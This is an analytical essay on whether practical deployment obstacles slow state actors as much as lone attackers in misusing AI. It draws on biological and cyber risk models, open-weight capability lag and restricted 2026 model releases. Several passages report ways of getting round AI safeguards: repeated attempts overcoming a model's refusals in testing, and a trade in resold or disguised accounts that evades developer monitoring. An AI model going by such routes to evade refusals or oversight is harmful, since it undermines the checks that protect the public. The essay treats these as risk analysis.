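# Whether the practical obstacles to using AI slow states as much as lone attackers

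## The argument from slow adoption, and the objection that states escape it

Artificial intelligence can make both useful and harmful work easier. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. But an actor who has such a model still needs equipment, materials, trained people, organisation, money and time to have an effect in the world with it. These requirements are practical obstacles, known as deployment friction.

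The brake argument is that deployment friction and the slow spread of new technology into regular use will delay or prevent early catastrophes in which people use AI to do harm. The objection is that these obstacles hold back lone actors, meaning individuals or very small groups without a state's resources, but may slow state actors much less, because governments already employ scientists, run laboratories and pay for long projects. State actors are government bodies and the groups or contractors that work under a government's direction. If the objection is right, slow adoption is reassuring only about lone actors.

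### Invention, application and diffusion

The idea of slow adoption comes from the history of technology. In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied it to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect it to transform economies over decades.

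The argument depends on distinguishing four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, that increase what AI can do. Innovation turns a method into a product that firms and consumers can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the product. Diffusion is the broader social process through which adoption rises, and it may require firms to reorganise and laws and norms to change. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives an example from legal practice in which a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion occurs when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

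The harm that errors can cause is one of several things that slow the later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, including criminal risk prediction, and found that most still used decades-old statistical techniques. When organisations did use complex models, the models could fail in ways that testing had missed. A sepsis warning tool from the software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own validation, but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied on the diagnosis it was meant to predict.

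Habits and workplaces also change slowly. The essay cites a survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those numbers are two years old, but the argument relies more on the precedent of electrification. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

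Tacit knowledge also slows adoption. This is the practical skill that people learn by doing and from colleagues, and that written instructions do not fully convey. Much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, so developers cannot simply give it to a model. They have to learn it sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 follow-up by the same two authors, puts the point as "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, yet almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. On their account, faster progress in the models does not by itself bring faster effects, and neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should move anyone much towards or away from their view.

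### From the economy to misuse

The brake argument extends this reasoning from the economy to deliberate harm. An attack is also an application of technology. Someone has to turn the model's general ability into a working tool or plan, learn to use it, get whatever the plan requires in the physical world, and make it work against a real target. If hospitals and law firms need years for the equivalent steps, attackers might too, and defenders would have those years to prepare.

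Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 guide gives some support to the idea that slow adoption also slows misuse. They write that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and refer to "non-technological barriers to both benefits and risks". But they do not conclude that misuse will be slow. They describe their economic and safety arguments as largely different, and acknowledge that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. The safety argument in the guide is mostly about whether people can keep control of AI systems, rather than what people do with systems they control.

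Narayanan and Kapoor drew the distinction more sharply in 2026, in an exchange with the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson granted that average GDP growth and unemployment below 5% fitted the picture of a normal technology, but he disagreed about risk. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), he pointed to cyber and biological dangers, held that AI carries emergent risks unknown even to its developers, and concluded that governments may have to keep some products off the market.

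They reply to him that their argument about jobs rests on the speed of diffusion, while their argument about misuse rests on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability, and on what society does to make itself resilient. They add that "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". This point, made by the two writers most likely to be cited for the brake argument, removes half of it.

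Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly calm, and they point to the history of automated tools for finding software flaws. These tools have for years worked on a scale no human can match, and anyone could download them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders still gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. They do not promise that the pattern will repeat smoothly, and they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended.

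Narayanan and Kapoor treat deployment friction, the other half of the brake argument, differently. On biological attacks, they list the steps that remain after AI has lowered the information barrier: procuring materials, getting access to specialised equipment and applying tacit know-how. They present these steps as places to intervene, for instance by screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials, whereas a defender of the brake argument would present them as grounds for expecting few attacks. An obstacle that someone still has to strengthen is poor evidence that the danger is already small. In the 2025 essay they do deny that bioterrorism is specifically an AI risk, arguing that information about such weapons is already widely available online. That argument concerns how little AI adds to the information people can already find, not the obstacles that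 remain once they have it.

Not all the mechanisms that slow the adoption of AI apply to someone who means harm. A hospital hesitates to use AI because a wrong output may kill a patient and lead to regulatory action or a lawsuit, but neither worry restrains an attacker. A failed phishing email has almost no consequences for its sender, so a criminal can learn by trial and error faster than a carmaker could allow itself to. The need for tacit knowledge does slow attackers too, at least where the attack involves work with the hands.

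Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI in the 2025 essay's discussion of arms races, not in the reply to Thompson. "We explicitly exclude military AI from our analysis", they write, because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own. They also leave cyberattacks on foreign countries out of that discussion, since its subject is accidents. Their pages on misuse have no such exclusion, but the examples there are phishing, the search for software vulnerabilities and bioterrorism. They do not settle whether an intelligence service that uses AI for a covert operation belongs under "military AI" or "misuse", and the objection about states depends on that case.

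No leading author therefore seems to have argued that slow adoption limits the misuse of AI. Readers can easily infer this from the literature on slow diffusion, and the argument deserves an answer on its merits, but it should not be attributed to Narayanan and Kapoor.

### Kinds of actor

"States" and "lone actors" are the two ends of a range, and several of the hardest cases fall in the middle.

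| Class | Relation to a government | What it can usually draw on |
|---|---|---|
| State agency | Part of the government: armed forces, intelligence services, official laboratories | Public money, permanent staff, secure facilities, legal authority |
| Contractor | Works under the government's direction | The state's money and protection, with its own staff and tools |
| Tolerated criminals | The government knows of them and leaves them alone, but does not direct them | Freedom from arrest at home, and their own earnings |
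| Organised group | Independent or hostile: a terrorist network, a criminal organisation | Some money and division of labour, no state facilities |
| Individual or very small group | None | Private means, public information, commercial services |

Agencies and contractors are state actors, but criminals whom a state only tolerates are not, although an outsider may struggle to tell whether the state is directing them. Like states, these criminals are safe from the police, but they may lack every other advantage states have. Only the last class consists of lone actors. An organised group can hire a chemist or rent a building, so evidence about a solitary novice does not apply to it.

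Models, data, skilled people and cloud services also move between state and non-state use, as the political scientist Qi Haotian points out in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants in a dialogue that the Brookings Institution helps to convene. Non-state actors can therefore buy or borrow some of what a government has.

### The objection in premises

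Neither the argument from slow adoption nor the objection that states escape it is easy to attribute to one writer. The argument closest to the objection is in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026) by Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy. Sullivan argues that the forces that slow civilian adoption weaken or even reverse in armed forces: rivalry rewards early use, people outside the institution suffer much of the harm from failure, and secrecy keeps critics away. However, he is writing about how fast militaries adopt AI, and a state whose army adopts it quickly may still face obstacles to using it in a covert attack. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) makes an opposing argument, that the conditions that make AI successful in commerce, such as plentiful data, may be missing in war.

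Part of the objection also appears in warnings about small groups rather than states. Kyle Chan, who opens the Brookings collection, warns that capabilities once confined to advanced militaries and large states may come within reach of small, non-expert groups, which presupposes that states already had them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even the high cost of training a leading model is insignificant for nation states, a point they use to argue against attempts to restrict who can have powerful AI.

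Put together, the objection runs as follows.

1. The obstacles that stand between a capable AI model and a catastrophe are lack of resources, laboratories, access and skill.
2. States have resources, laboratories, access and skill.
3. So the obstacles do not bind states.
4. So deployment friction leaves the risk from states untouched.

Premise 1 may list too few obstacles. It omits time, secrecy, coordination among many people, and the difficulty of making a weapon or a campaign behave as planned. It should also distinguish access to AI from access to a pathogen or a closed network. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them, are only months behind the most capable closed ones. If so, states have little advantage over individuals in access to AI models. The gap in skill may be narrowing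 too. Chan describes hundreds or thousands of AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out a sequence of actions under limited human direction, searching for security flaws in parallel, which would give a lone actor something like a staff.

Premise 2 is clearly true of some states but doubtful for others, and a country can have virologists without assigning them to a weapons programme.

The step to premise 3 is weaker than it looks. A binding constraint is the obstacle that currently limits an actor, so that easing any other changes little. For a novice with complete instructions and no laboratory, the binding constraint is the laboratory. A state has the laboratory, but a later obstacle may still limit it. The remark that attackers can skip organisational adoption also fits one person with a laptop best, whereas a ministry or an intelligence service is an organisation with procurement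 rules and established routines. Some of the friction that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in firms could therefore slow a state more than it slows a lone actor.

Premise 4 raises the question of what counts as risk from AI. Baseline risk is the risk an actor poses without AI, and added risk is the increase due to AI. Uplift is how much more an actor can do with AI than with the other means it already has. Qi likewise measures uplift against the actor's existing skills. The resources that free a state from deployment friction also raise its baseline, so they tend to shrink its uplift. For example, a government with fifty trained microbiologists has less to learn from a chatbot than a novice does.

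A small uplift can still add a lot of risk. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises a lone actor's yearly chance of causing some disaster from 0.01% to 0.1%, and a state's from 5% to 5.5%. The lone actor's chance grows tenfold and the state's by only a tenth, but the state's added risk is more than five times as large (0.5 percentage points compared with 0.09). The order could reverse if the state's baseline were lower or if there were many lone actors for each state. The premises don't specify these quantities, which will differ between a computer intrusion and an epidemic.

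The next section covers premise 1 and the step from it to premise 3, separating the obstacles that money and staff remove from those that they do not. How quickly governments obtain and adopt AI bears on premise 2. Premise 3 can be tested against cyber operations, where states and criminals do similar work, and against the record of past biological weapons programmes, where governments had money and laboratories for decades. Premise 4 depends on what AI adds to a state biological programme compared with what it adds to a novice's efforts, and on what it adds to state influence operations, which are covert or deceptive campaigns to shift what an audience believes or does. It also depends on restraints other than practical obstacles, such as deterrence, since a state that could act may still choose not to.

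## Which obstacles money and staff remove, and which they do not

A harmful project passes through several stages between the decision to act and the harm. A bigger budget helps with some stages, has little effect on others, and makes coordination and secrecy harder.

### What resources do at each stage

| Stage | What it requires | Effect of money and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Someone willing to cause the harm | Little. A government also has more people who must agree and more to lose |
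| Model access | A capable AI model without effective safeguards | Shrink an obstacle that is already low |
| Planning | Knowing what to do and in what order | Nearly remove it, since a state can hire experts |
| Materials and equipment | Supplies, tools and premises | Largely remove it, though big purchases leave traces |
| Hands-on work | Tacit knowledge and practice | Shrink it, since a team can train and try again |
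| Coordination | Making many people's work fit together | Create it, since a person alone has nobody to coordinate |
| Concealment | Staying undetected for long enough | Shrink it with secure sites and legal cover, but enlarge it with every new member of staff |
| Delivery | Reaching the target and having the intended effect | Shrink it by paying for tests, though the target may still behave unexpectedly |

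States and lone attackers differ least in their access to models. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) assume in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that every attacker has full use of the AI, because determined users can get round the safeguards on a closed model or modify an open-weight one. Access to materials also differs less than one might expect, at least in biology. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) examined attacks by one to five people. He reports expert estimates of $10,000 to $100,000 for the equipment to build a pathogen, and rates getting the materials as a medium obstacle and the laboratory work as a hard one.

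Money removes the obstacles in hands-on work only slowly. Righetti cites an estimate that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. His estimates for state biological programmes are in the same range, at $30 million for South Africa and $80 million for Iraq, although the cult's figure also covers chemical weapons. Aum tried several times to produce biological agents such as anthrax, then gave up and made the nerve agent sarin instead.

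Coordination and concealment get harder as a project grows. Five people form ten pairs who may need to keep each other informed, and 500 people form 124,750, so a large programme needs managers, departments and paperwork. Each additional person could also expose the project. If each had a 0.1% chance per year of doing so (an invented figure), independently of the others, the chance of exposure over five years would be 2.5% for a team of five and 92% for a staff of 500.

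A government can vet staff, punish leaks and divide the work so that few people know its purpose, which lowers the chance that any one person exposes the programme. Exposure is also less likely to stop a government, which may face sanctions and carry on, whereas a lone actor's project ends if police find the laboratory.

AI might ease these two obstacles as well. If AI agents took over part of the staff's work, a state could run a smaller programme, with fewer people to manage and fewer who could leak. A lone actor would gain labour without taking on accomplices. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) raises the further possibility that AI makes it easier for separate non-state actors to coordinate.

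### Multiplying the stages

If failure at any stage ends the project, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage:

P = p1 × p2 × … × pn

Each p is the chance of getting through a stage, given success at the earlier ones. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. They leave out model access, which both actors have, and count coordination as part of the hands-on work. The lone actor has already decided to attack, while the state has a 1% chance of deciding to.

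| Stage | Lone actor | State |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 1 (already made) | 0.01 |
| Planning | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Materials and equipment | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Hands-on work | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Delivery | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Concealment | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Success without AI** | 0.0009 | about 0.0038 |
| **Success if AI raises planning to 0.8 and 0.98** | 0.0036 | about 0.0042 |

AI makes the lone actor four times as likely to succeed and the state about 9% more likely. The state is still more dangerous, but AI adds about eight times as much risk from the lone actor (0.0027 compared with 0.00034). In the previous section's illustration, the state had the larger added risk because its baseline was 5% instead of 0.4%.

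The added risk equals the improvement at one stage multiplied by the chances of success at all the others. For the lone actor, planning improves by 0.6, but the other stages multiply to only 0.0045. For a state that has decided to act, planning improves by 0.08, and the other stages multiply to 0.43. The same improvement in planning would add almost a hundred times as much risk for that state, because it is far more likely to carry the plan out. Although the state's planning has less room to improve, its added risk is 0.034, more than twelve times the lone actor's. The lone actor's added risk is larger only when the calculation includes the 99% chance that the state never decides to act.

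In the example, a state that tries gets through all the practical stages 38% of the time and a lone actor 0.09% of the time. The claim that obstacles constrain states as much as lone actors is therefore plainly false if it means that the obstacles are as hard for states to overcome. The claim could also be about how much the obstacles limit what AI adds. The remaining obstacles limit how much a lone actor gains from a better plan, while a state's gain is limited because its plans were already good.

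Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, reach a similar view of biological research, though without calculations. They expect AI to give states less relative uplift because states are already highly capable. But they add that modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines them with specialist staff, proprietary data and automated laboratories.

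The result also depends on which stage AI improves. If AI helps with hands-on work instead of planning, and raises the lone actor's chance at that stage from 0.1 to 0.3 and the state's from 0.7 to 0.9, the lone actor's overall chance triples and the state's grows by 29%. The added risks are 0.0018 and 0.0011, much closer together than before. If AI improves both planning and hands-on work, the lone actor's overall chance grows twelvefold to 0.0108 and overtakes the state's, which grows by 40% to 0.0054. Chan and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that AI helps mainly with digital tasks and that physical work remains a substantial barrier, so the case in which only planning improves fits present evidence better.

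There is also a limit to how much improving one stage can help. Raising its probability from p to certainty multiplies the overall chance by 1/p. If AI removed every practical obstacle in the state's column, the state's overall chance would rise by a factor of 2.6, to 1%, which is the chance that it decides to act. That decision is this imaginary state's binding constraint, and better laboratories do not remove it. AI could still make the state more likely to act indirectly, for example by making an attack cheaper or easier to deny. The lone actor has no single constraint of that kind. Flawless hands-on work would raise the lone actor's chance tenfold, but only to 0.9%, because every other stage is also difficult.

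These comparisons are between one lone actor and one state, but the real numbers of each differ. If there were 100 committed lone actors and ten states, better planning would add 0.27 expected successes among the lone actors and 0.0034 among the states. If a successful state attack did a hundred times as much harm as a successful lone attack, better planning would add slightly more harm through states than through lone actors. AI could also change how many people try. For this reason, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* separates the rate of attempts from the rate of success, and examines whether AI help with planning enables more actors to attempt an attack or improves the execution of attacks.

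### How much time AI saves

Resources and AI also affect how long a project takes. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, a project that used to take time T now takes

T' = T[(1 − f) + f/s]

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a whole program runs when part of it is sped up. The formula assumes that the tasks are done one after another.

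If AI makes a quarter of the work in a 60-month programme five times faster (f = 0.25, s = 5), the programme takes 48 months. Even an infinitely fast AI could not bring it below 45 months, because construction, experiments and tests would take as long as before. If AI instead makes 85% of the work ten times faster (f = 0.85, s = 10), the programme takes about 14 months, which is about 4.3 times faster. A programme that has to build and test physical things could resemble the first case, while work done almost entirely on computers could resemble the second.

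Shortening a project helps lone actors more than their lower odds of success alone would suggest, because many of them give up. Drawing on terrorist case studies, a survey and other evidence, Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in at least a month, he estimates that roughly 16% would persist for six months and 8% for a year, with a range of 2% to 30% for the year. If AI cut a year's work to six months, about twice as many would still be working at the end. But he also concludes that an AI system that helped only the few novices who persist for a year would hardly raise novices' overall success rate, since most would stop early.

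Salaried staff do not drop out in this way, so a state gains less from this effect. It still benefits from a shorter programme, which gives outsiders less time to notice and react. In the invented example of 500 people, cutting the work from 60 to 48 months lowers the chance of exposure from 92% to 86%.

### Where the multiplication misleads

Stages are seldom independent. Someone who plans well is more likely than average to work well in a laboratory, so multiplying the average chances of passing each stage understates the chance of passing both. Suppose half of a group have a 0.4 chance at planning and a 0.2 chance at laboratory work, while the other half have no chance at either. The averages are 0.2 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.02, but the true average chance of passing both stages is 0.04.

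Local conditions can also make obstacles depend on one another. Qi argues in the Brookings collection that AI tools for biological design become most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak, materials cross borders easily and tacit knowledge circulates online. A country with all three weaknesses needs a single estimate of their combined effect, because separate estimates would miss how they reinforce one another.

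The simple formula also assumes that everyone gets only one attempt. A state that can pay for three independent attempts at the hands-on work, each with a 0.7 chance of success, gets through that stage 97% of the time. A lone actor with a 0.1 chance per attempt would get through 27% of the time if they managed three attempts. Money can therefore pay for more attempts even where it cannot buy skill directly, and a fixed probability per stage understates this advantage unless it already allows for repeated attempts.

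An attack can also partly succeed, as when a weapon works badly or an intrusion reaches only part of a network. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that treating each step as a plain success or failure ignores such cases, and that rare but enormous losses may account for much of the expected harm. P measures the chance of success but not the scale of the harm, even though scale is one of the main reasons to worry about states.

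Finally, the formula applies only when there is a known route to the harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reports that, as of August 2025, there had been no credible claims of AI models suggesting previously unknown pathways to biological weapons, so it treats AI as making steps on existing pathways easier. AI models may suggest new pathways in the future. There is a related problem when AI lets someone attempt an attack that was previously out of reach. Murray and colleagues point out that the baseline number of attempts is then zero, so multiplying it can't describe the new risk.

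### Published models that separate actors

Righetti's model resembles the stage model above but covers only lone actors. He multiplies six factors: the number of people with the relevant education and enough money, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share whom practical difficulties or the police would not stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, and the number of deaths if it does. He estimates the first four separately for about 150,000 people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 200 million others.

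He then imagines a future AI system that can coach people through both the laboratory work and the operational planning. The share of doctorate holders who can make a virus doubles from 20% to 40%, and the share of bachelor's degree holders who can do so rises elevenfold, from 1% to 11%. The doctorate holders start from a higher baseline and gain proportionally less, as the state does in the worked example. Before AI, they account for a higher yearly chance of an attack (0.35% compared with 0.1%), even though the bachelor's degree holders outnumber them by more than a hundred to one.

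Overall, Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone actor rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The 90% range for the second figure is 0.15% to 13%, so the estimate is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. All these estimates assume no new safeguards.

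Righetti's model cannot show whether states gain less from AI than lone actors do, because it leaves out state programmes, which he says need a separate analysis. He chose lone actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to make a difference. That is a sound reason to study them first, but it also means his sevenfold increase comes from a group for which he expected a large effect.

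Murray and colleagues cover the whole range of actors, but only for cyberattacks. Their nine scenarios use the research organisation RAND's five-level scale, which runs from amateur attempts to top-priority operations by the most capable states. In each scenario they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. They split the chance of success into steps, such as gaining entry, moving through the network and taking data out, and make each step conditional on the one before, which deals with part of the independence problem. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes how to set a baseline with little or no use of AI and then estimate how each factor changes as AI systems improve on chosen tests.

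With the AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in amateur phishing. They fell in the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks by criminal groups on large companies. Murray and colleagues found no consistent relation between an attacker's level and the uplift, so these results do not confirm that states gain least.

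The decrease for state espionage is also weak evidence. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, the researchers asked a language model to answer in the role of five experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. Some of the model's answers were that AI tools would hinder or mislead skilled operators, which is possible. But the model's ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline, and this alone lowered the averages. In the ransomware scenario, the only one where the two could be compared, the human experts' estimates of the increase were much larger than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

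Expected losses rise well above the October 2025 level when the researchers assume AI that can solve every task in their two tests. For attacks on large infrastructure by highly capable institutions, existing AI could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits, according to the language model's answers, but the stronger AI probably could. A skilled organisation may therefore gain little until AI reaches its own level and then gain a good deal. The planning example does not show this pattern because it starts the state close to the ceiling. In the espionage scenario, however, the stronger AI improved the chance of success no more than the weaker AI did.

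Estimates for states are scarce partly because developers have mostly planned for other attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects descriptions of attackers from the published safety policies of twelve AI developers. For biological and other weapons of mass destruction, these descriptions range from people without subject expertise to well-resourced expert groups, and none mentions a state. Google DeepMind's policy mentions "well-resourced state actors", but in connection with cyberattacks.

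Zhang proposes that evaluators specify an attacker's technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they run a test. This would distinguish a wealthy novice from a poor expert, whereas a label such as "well-resourced" covers several obstacles at once. But Murray and colleagues note that nobody can run a realistic trial of AI assistance with the most capable states, so estimates of their uplift rest on expert judgement and on what becomes known about their operations.

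## How quickly governments obtain and adopt AI

The objection that states escape practical obstacles assumes they have capable AI models and organisations able to use them. Most states host no company that builds leading models. Those that do still have to buy the models, approve them, connect them to official data and persuade staff to change how they work.

### Who can use the strongest models

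Developers run closed models on their own computers and let customers use them through accounts, which the developer can monitor and cancel. Developers who publish a model's weights give up that control. The strongest closed models come from American companies, while the strongest open-weight ones come mostly from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

| Actor | Strongest closed models | Open-weight models | What can interrupt access |
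|---|---|---|---|
| US government agencies | By agreement with the developer, sometimes before public release | Yes | Disputes with developers, slow approval, orders from the White House |
| Chinese government agencies | Through disguised or resold accounts, if at all | Yes, from domestic developers | The developer closes accounts that it detects |
| States without a leading developer | By agreement with a foreign company | Yes | The company or its government |
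| Individuals | Public versions with safeguards | Yes, if they can buy or rent the hardware | The developer closes the account |

China's government can use Chinese companies' open-weight models without depending on a foreign supplier. This gives it little head start, because other governments and individuals can download the same files as soon as the companies publish them.

### How far open-weight models lag

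The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index, which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores of individual models are less certain than the average suggests. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later, scored 159.4, but their uncertainty ranges overlap.

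In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It estimates that two Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier in computer attacks by 4 to 7 months, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner security exercises to problems that call for ten years' experience. On these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as two American models from February. AISI also tested whether models could carry out long attacks by themselves on simulated company networks. In one 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as an American model from November 2025. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than tasks and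 the networks had no active defenders.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the organisation's findings, has a newer figure from October 2026, which puts the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months based on GLM-5.3. This does not prove that the lag has grown since July, because Epoch used different tests and a later model. Government testers have also found a substantial gap. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder, a joint British and American test found that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

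A lag in months is a poor measure of the gap in capability, because a constant six-month lag leaves open-weight models further and further behind if closed models improve quickly. In April 2026, AISI measured some of the largest jumps in capability it had seen, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and from GPT-5.5. The American models that GLM-5.2 matched all predate those jumps, and AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce them.

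A state and an individual who both rely on open-weight models face the same lag. Safeguards hardly slow either of them. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, a few repeated attempts were enough to get past the refusals. Running the models is also cheap. AISI estimates that one long run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the older Anthropic models. A state's advantage is scale, since it can pay for thousands of runs at once and employ people to adapt the model. That advantage shrinks over time, since Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the leading models within a year.

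### Restricted releases in 2026

A government could gain a larger advantage if developers shared their strongest models with officials but not the public. Something like this began in April 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a limited group of technology companies, financial firms and others to look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic briefed senior US officials on the model's offensive and defensive uses before the release, according to The Straits Times' *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic’s powerful Mythos*.

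However, early knowledge of the model did not lead to early use. On 14 April the federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, told Cabinet departments that his office was preparing protections that would let agencies begin using Mythos, but he did not promise access or a date. Eight weeks later, agency technology leaders still had no clear direction from the White House on how to obtain and use Mythos (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*).

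On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The German broadcaster DW reports that officials had cited the danger of misuse by military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and objected that the process was neither transparent nor fair. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the restrictions also cut off parts of the National Security Agency, the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, from Mythos 5.

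Berker (2026) reported in *US allows limited re-release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* that, two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 organisations, including government agencies. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in phases at the government's request, and officials approved its first customers one at a time, according to TAG24's *US govt allows limited access to Anthropic's banned Mythos AI model*. The government later lifted the controls on Anthropic's models. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that the public could then use Fable 5, the version with strong safeguards, again, while Mythos 5 stayed with trusted partners.

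Allied governments had less control over their access. In May the European Union still had no access to Mythos Preview, and Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that European banks, software companies and governments could not test their defences against it. Britain's AISI, by contrast, had tested the model. Anthropic has since extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries*.

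These releases gave some state bodies a lead, but delays used up part of it. Suppose a restricted model is seven months ahead of the best open-weight one. An agency that receives it on the first day has seven months before outsiders have anything as capable, but only two if approval takes five months. The restrictions also cover only some models. The White House's voluntary review of new models reportedly does not extend to open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

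### Disguised and resold accounts

An actor that cannot get an account openly may obtain one through intermediaries. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a growing trade in such access that serves both state-sponsored and criminal hackers. Some tools create accounts in bulk to exploit free trials. Other services pool many accounts behind one connection, which spreads the cost and makes it harder for the developer to recognise a single user's activity. Operators can also resell access without permission. Hackers may also steal access. In March 2026 criminals compromised a widely used program for connecting to AI services, which could have exposed many customers' access keys.

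Google's examples include groups linked to China that used software anyone can download. Those groups would have had less reason to use it if they had a better official route to American models. In getting access to these models, a state-linked group may have little advantage over a criminal except money to replace accounts that developers close.

The accounts sold in this trade usually give access to the public version of a model, with its safeguards, and not to a restricted one such as Mythos 5. The developer can also still study what users ask for. Google, for example, has learned about these groups partly from their use of its Gemini model, and it disables the accounts it identifies. A covert unit that wants privacy can instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, but these models lag behind the leading closed ones.

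### Two theories of adoption

Once an organisation has a model, it still has to learn to use it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains why militaries differ in how well they adopt innovations. According to his adoption-capacity theory, the two separate obstacles are financial cost and organisational change. Financial cost depends on the unit price and on whether civilian buyers have already paid to develop the underlying technology. Organisational change is how far a military must alter its recruitment, training, doctrine and careers to use the innovation well. Horowitz expects an organisation to manage such change better if it defines its main task broadly, spends money on experiments and is young. Age matters because older organisations have more people with a stake in existing routines.

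Innovations differ in how much money and how much organisational change they require. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required a new way of fighting at sea, so few navies mastered them. Suicide bombing was cheap, but an armed group had to reorganise itself to practise it. Horowitz found that older groups with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not adopt it, while several newer groups did.

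A state that wants to train a leading AI model needs a lot of money, but AISI's figures for simulated attacks show that using one costs little. Horowitz's theory therefore implies that many actors will be able to afford AI and that organisational change will decide who benefits. Wealth doesn't automatically make that change easier for a state. A large army may have more to change than a small unit, and a lone actor has no organisation to change.

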